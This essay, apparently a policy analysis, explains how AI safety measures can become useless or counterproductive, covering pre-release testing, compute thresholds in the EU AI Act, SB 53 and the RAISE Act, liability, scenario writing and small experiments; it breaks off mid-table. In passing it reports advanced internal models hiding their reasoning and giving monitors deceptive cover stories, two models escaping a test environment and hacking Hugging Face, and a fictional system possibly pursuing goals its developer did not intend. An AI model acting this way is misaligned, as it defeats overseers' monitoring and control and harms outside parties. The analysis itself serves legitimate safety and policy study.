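# When AI safety measures stop working and when they do harm: collapse and reversal

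## What is the difference between a safety measure that stops working and one that does harm?

An AI safety measure is anything people do to lower the risk of harm from artificial intelligence, such as a law, a company's test of a new model, a training method or a research programme. Every measure rests on assumptions about how AI will develop and how people will respond to it. For example, a law that singles out models by the amount of computing used to train them assumes that models trained with more computing tend to be more dangerous. When such an assumption turns out false, the measure may stop lowering the risk, which is *collapse*, or begin to raise it, which is *reversal*. Neither term is standard. Writers on AI safety usually call a collapsed measure "ineffective" and say that a reversed one "backfires" or is "net negative".

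### An example: testing a model before release

One safety measure is to test a new AI model before the public can use it. Testers check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the company holds back or alters a model that does too well. The tests assume a *threat model*, an account of who or what causes the harm and by what steps. Here, an outsider gets access to the released model and misuses it. The tests also assume a *scenario*, a description of how AI develops and how people respond. They suit a scenario in which a model can do little damage until its maker releases it.

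METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, questioned that scenario in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares release tests to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing before release makes sense for those products because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can do harm before its maker releases it. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms by outside users. But such testing does little against theft, because a thief can take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as soon as they exist. An employee might also misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, and METR argued that tests do nothing about either danger if they come after internal use has begun.

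The scenario has weakened since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models. If the companies stop releasing their strongest models, a test that determines whether a model is released will have no effect on them.

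### Direct effect, collapse and reversal

The *direct effect* of a measure, in a given scenario, is a subtraction:

direct effect = risk without the measure − risk with the measure

Risk can be any sensible quantity, such as the chance of a serious incident within a year, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one. A measure collapses when its direct effect falls to about zero because the assumed scenario does not hold. In a partial collapse, the direct effect falls to somewhere between its full value and zero. A measure reverses when its direct effect becomes negative, so that the measure itself raises the risk.

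Suppose the yearly risk without tests is 10 percentage points in every scenario, and only the source of the risk changes. Suppose also that the tests remove two-thirds of the risk from outsiders who use released models, but none of the risk from theft or internal use.

| Scenario | Risk from outsiders | Risk from theft and internal use | Total risk with the tests | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
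| Companies release models soon after training | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 (full effect) |
| Companies use models internally for months, then release them | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 (partial collapse) |
| Companies never release their strongest models | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 (collapse) |
| Companies never release them, and the tests cause accidents | 0 | 10 | 11 | −1 (reversal) |

In the first three rows, the tests catch the same two-thirds of outside misuse, but their direct effect drops from 6 to 0 because the danger has moved to places where nobody is testing.

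The result in the last row needs a separate cause. For example, testers who want to see the worst a model can do might remove its refusals and connect it to the internet, and the model might then damage someone's real systems. That accident adds one point of risk. In the first row, the same accident would only reduce the direct effect from 6 to 5, and few people would call the tests harmful for that reason. Reversal, like collapse, therefore depends on the scenario as well as the measure.

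The subtraction holds other people's behaviour fixed. If a company spends less on security because its models passed their tests, the added risk comes from the company's decision and doesn't count as a direct effect of the tests. Such reactions can matter a great deal, and counting them separately shows how a measure with no direct effect can still leave the world worse off.

### Bad execution is a different problem

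A more ordinary failure is unreliability, where the scenario holds but somebody does the job badly. Suppose companies release their models quickly, as in the first row, but the testers get three days instead of three weeks and catch only a third of the outside misuse. The direct effect falls from 6 to 3. A partial collapse could produce the same drop, so the number alone is not enough to tell them apart.

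We can tell an unreliable test from a collapsed one by supposing that the testers have all the time and skill they could want. Flawless testing would remove all 9 points of outside risk in the first row but no risk in the third. More money for testing therefore fixes an unreliable test but is wasted on a collapsed one.

In practice, collapse can be hard to distinguish from poor work at first. Companies have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out to catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a deceptive "cover story". A company that misses a dangerous plan for this reason may well conclude that its monitors need to read more carefully. But if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, the measure has collapsed because the assumption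 behind it has failed, and more careful reading will not restore the protection.

### Compared with what?

How bad a collapse is depends on what it is compared with. Compared with doing nothing, the only losses from a collapsed measure are the testers' salaries and perhaps some weeks of delay. By that comparison, collapse seems mildly disappointing and reversal is the greater concern.

The other baseline is the best alternative use of the same money, people, time or political attention. Economists call its value the *opportunity cost*. METR named several candidates, including testing earlier in development, better security for model weights, monitoring of internal use, and protection for whistleblowers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the budget for release tests could have paid for security and monitoring that remove 40% of the risk from theft and internal use. These measures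 would have removed 0.4 points in the first scenario, where the tests removed 6, and 4 points in the third, where the tests removed none.

This gap is called *regret*. In a given scenario, it is the result of the best available option minus the result of the option chosen. With equal budgets and only these two options, the tests have a regret of 0 in the first scenario and 4 in the third. In the second scenario, the tests still remove 2 points of risk, but the alternative would have removed 2.8, so a partly collapsed measure can still reduce risk and be the wrong choice.

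In the fourth scenario, which is a reversal, the regret is 5 points. Only 1 of them comes from the accidents that the tests caused, and the other 4 are the same forgone protection as in the third scenario. Someone who worries only about measures that do harm would therefore overlook four fifths of the loss.

This reasoning holds only if the two options compete. METR considered testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient, and did not want companies to give it up. A company that can afford both the tests and the security loses only the money it spent on the tests when the tests collapse. The loss is larger when a budget, team or legislative session has room for only one of the two.

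### What engineers call a dangerous failure

Engineers who build protective equipment for factories, railways and chemical plants have standard terms for failed protection, and these terms conflict with ordinary usage. Their main reference is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. The standard covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. The commission's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, and the blade must stop within one second.

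Now suppose the switch jams. The machine runs as before and the jammed switch itself injures nobody, but the next operator who lifts the cover to clean the blade may lose a hand. IEC 61508 classes the jam as a *dangerous failure*, one that "prevents a safety function from operating when required" (quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). The jam is dangerous because it removes the operator's protection from a blade that was already sharp. A "dangerous" failure in this sense is therefore the counterpart of collapse, though the word would surprise anyone who thinks of a useless safety measure as harmless.

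Partial collapse has a counterpart too, since a failure also counts as dangerous if it "decreases the probability that the safety function operates correctly when required". A separate technical report, ISO/TR 12489, distinguishes partial from complete failures. IADC Lexicon's *Dangerous Failure* gives the report's general definition, a failure that "tends to impede" a safety action, and IADC Lexicon's *Critical Dangerous Failure* gives the stronger one, "complete inhibition" of that action. Counting every failure that lowers the probability of correct operation as dangerous can be awkward. In Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineer considers adding a second ground pin to a chip as a backup. The extra pin makes the circuit safer but arguably doubles the count of dangerous failures, since losing either pin lowers the chance that the protection works.

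A *safe failure*, by contrast, is one that "results in the spurious operation of the safety function". For example, the brake stops the blade although nobody has touched the cover. Such an unnecessary shutdown interrupts production, and Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, described the consequences as mainly economic, but added that stopping and restarting a large plant unexpectedly can bring risks of its own. Those risks are the closest this scheme comes to reversal, though the failure is still classified as safe. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, contains a clearer example of reversal. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but if a clamp needs power to hold a tool, cutting the power releases the tool, so designers must not use that method there.

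Engineers also ask whether anybody notices the failure. A *detected* dangerous failure sets off an alarm, so operators can stop the machine or post a guard until someone repairs the protection. An *undetected* one stays hidden until the next scheduled test or until someone needs the protection. Lundteigen and Rausand put a shutdown valve that fails to close in the undetected class, because valves usually have few built-in diagnostics. Lundteigen explained that undetected dangerous failures matter most in the calculations because they leave a plant unprotected for longest. The remedies are regular tests, added diagnostics, or a redesign that turns a dangerous failure into a safe one. For example, a relay that needs current during normal running will trigger the shutdown if the current fails.

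When an AI safety measure collapses, the collapse will probably go undetected. If companies keep their strongest models internal, testers can go on testing the weaker models that reach the public, and those models can go on passing. The results would not show that most of the risk now comes from the internal models. Someone would have to check separately the assumption that released models carry most of the risk, because a release test doesn't check it.

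### Where the analogy stops

IEC 61508 mainly concerns faults, where a part wears out or somebody designs, programs or installs it wrongly. A measure can also collapse without having any fault.

The contrast is not absolute. Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis, and IEC listed incorrect specifications and missing safety requirements among the causes of dangerous failures. Lundteigen gave the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but never detects smoke because someone installed it in the wrong place. An example from ZVEI is almost exactly collapse. A driverless factory vehicle brakes when it senses a person ahead, but if a burst pipe wets the floor, it can no longer stop in time, even though its sensor and brakes work as well as before. ZVEI called this "indirect degradation" but then set it aside to concentrate on equipment faults.

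The usual measure of a safety function, the *risk reduction factor*, cannot represent harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a safety function that is needed once a year and fails on 0.5% of those occasions. The hazardous event then happens once in 200 years instead of once a year, so the factor is 200. The factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure, which cannot exceed 1, so its lowest possible value is 1, for a safety function that is useless. The factor also covers only the dangers that reach the function. A release test could keep a factor of 200 against outside misuse while all the risk shifted to theft, and the test's direct effect would then be zero.

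Two further differences make the AI case harder. IEC noted that IEC 61508 does not cover the precautions needed against people who set out to defeat the protection, whereas thieves and deliberate misusers are central to the threat models for AI. Lundteigen also estimates that an industrial plant runs for 10 to 30 years, which gives its owner time to record failures and correct the original estimates. The scenario behind release testing has not stayed stable for that long. METR published its objections in January 2025, and by November 2026 staff at two leading companies were debating whether to release their strongest models at all.

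## What does collapse look like in practice?

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. These laws make a good case study because they express an assumption about danger as a number, and anyone who knows how much computing a model used can check it against that number. Most collapses are harder to measure. For example, a safety test loses its value if the model recognises it as a test, and the threat of a lawsuit may not restrain a developer who is afraid of falling behind competitors.

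### Laws that count computing

The number of additions and multiplications used to train an AI model is a rough measure of the computing that went into it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses California's threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

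The original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act follows California and reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also drops the original's coverage of "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That exclusion could matter, since a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

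Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and successful work. If a law counted only the computing used in pretraining, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving computing to later stages. All three laws close this gap. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the law firm Davis Polk describes the same rule in New York. The EU also counts cumulative computing, and the preamble to its Act includes computing used to generate artificial training data. None of the three counts the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions, even though a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems.

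### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Lawmakers who set these thresholds assumed that danger rises with training computing. The assumption has good evidence behind it as long as training methods stay the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then related capability to computing with a simple equation:

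C = k log F + b

Here C is the model's capability and F is the number of training operations. The constant k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b stays fixed, a model trained with more computing is more capable, so a threshold on F works as a threshold on C.

But b rises every year as researchers find better methods. This affects a threshold because, with C fixed, log F must fall by Δb/k when b rises by Δb. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the computing needed for a given capability shrinks each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

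A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will therefore need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The number of operations falls below the thresholds in California and New York almost at once, and below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The value of k comes from only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and across these families the plausible yearly gain ranges from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The table repeats the calculation with several of the paper's estimates.

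| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (using Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9 times (looking only at models with the best methods) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 20 times (using Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

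Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a tenfold margin lasts less than two years.

The two-year column is probably less reliable than the one-year column. The equation assumes that better methods help large and small training runs equally, and many don't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If gains shrink like this for smaller runs, matching an old model with very little computing will be harder than the table shows.

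The arithmetic shows that a *fixed* level of capability falls below the line, which may not mean that the law has collapsed. Developers might use the better methods on ever larger runs. Each year's leading models would then stay above the line, and only models that imitate last year's leaders would fall below it. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the threat model. The imitators matter to someone who worries about help with building a biological weapon, because the help is just as dangerous when it takes a sixth of the computing. Someone who worries about abilities that no model has had before can ignore them, as long as the leading models stay above the line.

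### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. Many took considerably fewer, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The rules on counting later training are sensible, but they therefore do not bring these models over the 10²⁶ threshold.

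*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally assumed Claude models took more computing to train than they did. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would put it at some disadvantage. A policymaker relying on outside estimates in 2026 would have believed that SB 53 applied to models it did not cover. Engineers would call this an undetected dangerous failure, and it came to light only because Anthropic chose to announce it. As long as other developers keep their figures secret, outsiders can't tell how many of their models also fall below the law's threshold.

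Anthropic has probably trained some models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out the company's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded it. How much of the law still works depends a good deal on whether they did.

### How far each law has collapsed

California's law has partly collapsed. A company that has trained a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and it remains one even if its next model is smaller. If Anthropic has ever trained a frontier model, it must still publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and that framework must cover the internal use of its frontier models.

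Many of the duties, however, apply model by model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one (Mayer Brown, 2025). A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations needs no such report, however capable it is. So in the law's first year, the reporting requirement did not apply to most of the models released by one leading developer.

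The gap is wider for a company that has never crossed the threshold. At the sixfold rate, a newcomer in 2027 could use about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ to train in 2025. It would never become a frontier developer, so it would have no obligations under the law.

California's regulators cannot designate a dangerous model as covered if it falls below the threshold, because the law's definition depends on computing alone. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A threshold that loses most of its meaning in one or two years could easily stay in law for a couple of legislative sessions.

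New York's law will have the same weakness from its first day, because it takes effect four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. Legislators revised the act before its effective date, but they kept the computing threshold and removed distilled models from its coverage.

The EU's law has held up best, partly because its threshold is lower. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10²⁵ would bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some of them fall between the two thresholds. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament or the Council can object, and the Act lists improved algorithms among the reasons for doing so. These powers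 make the law much less prone to collapse, but only if the Commission uses them, and it can't rely on the threshold to identify which models below it are dangerous.

### An incident that the threshold may not explain

Some of SB 53's failures are probably unrelated to its computing threshold. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no rule in SB 53 required it to.

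Accounts of the reason differ. In the remarks that 凤凰网 covered, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ line. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported state officials' view that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A theft of confidential data could fall far short of that.

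OpenAI's own proposals also suggest that lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵, or even to zero, would probably not by itself have made the company report the hack. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that gets past another company's security controls. Neither change would affect the threshold.

### The case for keeping a threshold

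Defenders of thresholds have a better argument if they present computing as an easy first filter rather than a measure of danger. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will take, but test results arrive only once the model exists. Adding up operations takes almost no effort, while a serious search for dangerous abilities can take a team of specialists weeks. Very large training runs also need expensive data centres that are hard to hide. A threshold lets regulators ignore thousands of small models and spend their limited time on the few that might matter.

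This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, which creates only a presumption. A developer above the line can argue that its model is not especially risky, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The defence is weaker for the American thresholds. A filter is useful because someone takes a closer look afterwards, but under the state laws nobody does that for a model below the line, so the first decision about it is also the final one.

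SB 53's supporters can reply that they never expected it to be final. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It presents the law as a way out, because the law makes companies produce evidence that later laws can build on. Anthropic likewise called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported the bill. On this view, a partial collapse is less serious, because the law still produces frameworks, some reports and experience in running the system. But the evidence is then skewed towards the models trained with the most computing power, and if danger is moving to models trained with less, legislators most need to learn about those.

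The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also compared the proposed threshold with leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for most Claude models. It didn't address the concern about small companies, which grows over time because more firms will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as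 computing gets cheaper.

A revenue test like the $500 million one in the state laws would exempt most of these firms from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a small company that builds something dangerous very efficiently. If the sixfold rate is right, cutting the threshold tenfold would restore the old coverage for only about 15 months. How often to revise the threshold depends partly on how burdensome each revision is.

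Another repair is to replace the count of operations with a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories pace themselves with common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, because a model that reaches a low loss with less computing still has a low loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore collapse if developers made most of their further progress in that stage. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. These measures are closer to the danger but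 much more expensive to apply than a count of operations, which was attractive because it was cheap.

The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would monitor large data centres. backslashN cites Plan A, which would let everyone share new algorithms on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less computing than the planners supposed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the newest methods are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model still needs 10²⁶. Another commenter concluded only that a pause under such an agreement could not last as long, which would be a partial collapse because the agreement is meant to gain time.

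### Liability in a race

A liability law makes a developer pay for harm that its AI causes. This lowers risk because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can earn $20 billion by using a model it has not tested properly, with a 10% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. If the developer expects to pay in full, its expected bill is $50 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it will hold the model back.

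Even a well-written, carefully enforced law can fail to deter a developer. If the accident is a loss of control so severe that the courts have only a one-in-fifty chance of ever collecting the money, the expected bill drops from $50 billion to $1 billion, and the developer goes ahead. A race can have the same result even when the courts can collect. If holding back would hand $60 billion of business to a rival, an expected bill of $50 billion no longer deters the developer.

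The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses liability as an example of a measure that can miss the important part of a problem. The example borrows its characters from the group's *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a detailed story. In 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its AI research fiftyfold, but it is not sure that Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but shutting the system down would mean giving up the lead.

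In this scenario, a liability law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it has almost no direct effect on the main danger. It has no apparent influence at the decisive moment because OpenBrain is thinking about DeepCent rather than a court case.

### Finding the collapse by writing out a scenario

The AI Futures Project tests policies with a method it calls *scenario scrutiny*. A policy's supporter writes a plausible, concrete scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests. If an AI company could gain by ignoring a rule, the writer has to let it do so or explain why it doesn't. If the writer can't find any point at which the policy changes the outcome, the policy has probably collapsed.

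The exercise can also improve a plan. In one of the group's own scenarios, the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the group realised that a reliable agreement would need verification technology that mostly did not exist yet. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and this changed the group's priorities for the present.

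Thresholds would have been an easy subject for the same treatment. Suppose a supporter of SB 53 had written a story set in 2026 before the bill passed. In the story, a large developer finds better training methods, builds one of the world's strongest models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in California. Under SB 53, the release triggers no transparency report because the model falls below the law's compute threshold. A page of fiction would have been enough to show that the law needed either an adjustable threshold or a way to add models by name.

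One objection to the liability example is that its scenario is unrealistic. The main danger may be criminals misusing AI, in which case courts and companies will survive long enough for lawsuits to matter. The AI Futures Project accepts this objection. It sees debate about which futures are plausible as a benefit of the exercise, since that is often where people really disagree. It objects instead to people who already expect a race and a loss of control but still recommend liability.

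Another objection is that liability was meant to solve only one part of the problem. The group accepts this too, and says its method is most useful for "grand plans". For a more modest measure, it suggests adding the measure to the future the writer expects by default. If nothing changes, the writer looks for a different future in which the measure helps, then asks how likely that future is and how much they had to change the original story to reach it. This test is fairer to liability, and I expect liability to do better on it, since misuse and ordinary accidents are plausible.

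The group lists several limits of the method. Passing the test is weak evidence that a policy is good, because almost any policy looks good in a story written to suit it. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid, which is reasonable to demand but isn't a reason to award the contract. Uncertainty is also hard to show in a story, because the story has to follow one path and reads awkwardly if the author attaches a probability to every turn. As a result, readers may argue over incidental details or fail to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

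The equilibrium question also has a weakness. A reader of the essay objected that governments often act out of pride or impulse, citing American tariffs. The group agrees that people do not always act in their own interests, and asks only that writers who rely on this explain why.

The group thinks the most serious danger is becoming attached to a single scenario. People tend to rate an event as more likely once they have pictured it in detail, and even an author's best guess about the future may be improbable. A planner who had read only the OpenBrain story might discard liability altogether, and then have nothing to deter careless releases if the race never came. The group recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and preferring policies that work in a good number of them.

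## What does reversal look like, and how can it be told apart from collapse in advance?

A safety measure reverses only if it makes something worse. A computing threshold that misses a dangerous model doesn't do this, because the model is as dangerous as it was before. Researchers can observe reversal in small systems by running the same task with and without a safety measure and comparing the results. Three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this, and in each the same kind of safeguard helped in some conditions and seemed to do harm in others.

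### Interrupting an agent that seems about to fail

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching for facts and then writing an answer. One common safeguard is a second model, a critic, that watches the steps and interrupts when it predicts failure. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that, given a step from a failing run and a step from a successful one, rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. The critic could interrupt up to three times per task. In one version of the experiment, an interruption undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while in the other it only added a warning.

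The results varied widely. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and only 35% to 39% with it. GLM-4.7 scored 70% without the critic and 67% to 70% with it. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the score of a weak agent, Qwen-3-8B, rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with warnings.

A short calculation explains how an accurate critic can do harm. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent would complete if left alone. Interruptions rescue a share r of the failures and spoil a share d of the successes. Out of all tasks, they therefore rescue (1 − p)r and spoil pd, so they help only if

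(1 − p)r > pd, or equivalently p < r/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues state the same condition as a failure rate above d/(r + d). The direct effect, measured in failed tasks avoided, is the difference between the two sides of the first inequality. If r and d stay the same while the agent improves, a critic that used to help will start to do harm once the failure rate falls below d/(r + d).

In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the cut-off at 18%. On its own, Qwen-3-8B completed about 11% of those tasks, which is below the cut-off, so the formula correctly predicted a gain.

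The cut-off for MiniMax is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. The rates it lists for MiniMax, 0.12 and 0.35, give a cut-off of about 25%. The paper also reports a "disruption-to-recovery ratio" of 7.3 to 1, which would give a cut-off of about 12% if treated as d/r. But that ratio compares numbers of spoiled and rescued tasks, not rates, and an agent that usually succeeds has more successes to spoil than failures to rescue. The ratio also doesn't match the counts behind the rates, which are 62 spoiled tasks and 61 rescued ones, a ratio of about 1 to 1.

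The HotPotQA scores do fit the ratio. A perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have gained MiniMax 4 points, so interruptions rescue about 4 tasks in 100. At 7.3 tasks spoiled for each one rescued, they would spoil about 29, for a net loss of 25 points, which is close to the actual loss. This implies that interruption rescues about 11% of failing runs (r) and spoils about 46% of successful ones (d), so it helps only when the success rate is below about 20%. MiniMax's success rate was 64%, so interruption was bound to hurt it.

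The agent had already solved all the spoiled tasks in its first step or two. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" at once, but after three interruptions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. MiniMax used up its steps without giving an answer in 46% of its HotPotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3% without it.

A better critic would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotPotQA with no interruptions. In a test comparing the critic with equally frequent random interruptions, it scored 51% with the critic and 49% with the random interruptions. Even a critic that predicted perfectly would have added only 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Running each task twice and keeping the better result could have added 7 to 11 points, if there were a reliable way to tell which result was better.

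The experiment measured task success, not catastrophe, and the formula gives rescued and spoiled tasks equal weight. If preventing a failure matters v times as much as avoiding a spoiled success, the cut-off becomes vr/(vr + d). With MiniMax's HotPotQA rates, raising v from 1 to 100 moves the cut-off from 20% to 96%. Interruptions that lower a quiz agent's success rate could therefore be well worth using on an agent that can empty a bank account.

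The ALFWorld gain was also close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and Vasudev and colleagues tested only simple interruptions. They warn that rates measured on one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) studied a milder measure, an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten people living in a residential facility under an authority figure, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B playing all ten. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted. Some or all of the agents received the extra instruction.

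Fukui scored each group on an index that rises with sexual content and private thoughts (text in brackets or asterisks) and falls with protective language. When all ten agents had the instruction, the index in English was 1.84 standard deviations lower than when none had it, but in Japanese it was 0.77 standard deviations higher. The Japanese figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.92).

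A larger study of 1,174 runs covered 16 languages. The index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. But across the eight languages where it rose, taken together, the effect of adding more instructed agents was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For most of them, the evidence fits collapse better than reversal. The Japanese result also did not recur in two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next, where the instruction had no clear effect.

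A higher index also may not mean more harm. The difference between the two groups of languages came from private thoughts, while sexual and protective content did not differ significantly. An agent that retreats into private thoughts may be giving up on resistance or only expressing unease, and counting keywords doesn't show which. At the turn where the script forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused more often in Japanese (74%) than in English (37%). Fukui discounts the Japanese refusals because they were mostly appeals to the group to protect one another and seldom challenged the person responsible.

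The instruction was in English in every condition, so the Japanese result might come from the mismatch between languages. Fukui acknowledges this and did not test a Japanese version of the instruction alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that safety instructions do harm in Japanese, but better evidence that testing an instruction in English can't establish what it will do in other languages.

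Fukui also tried to fix the problem by telling agents to address one another as individuals. The index was higher than with the safety instruction alone, in both Japanese and English.

### One guardrail in seven models

In a trial with 151 people, a three-minute lesson called "Think First, Verify Always" raised scores on AI-related security decisions from 57% to 65%. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) turned the lesson into a guardrail of short instructions for AI models and tested it in 12,180 trials on seven models. The table shows how the guardrail changed each type of error, so a minus sign means it helped.

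| Type of error | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral Saba | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
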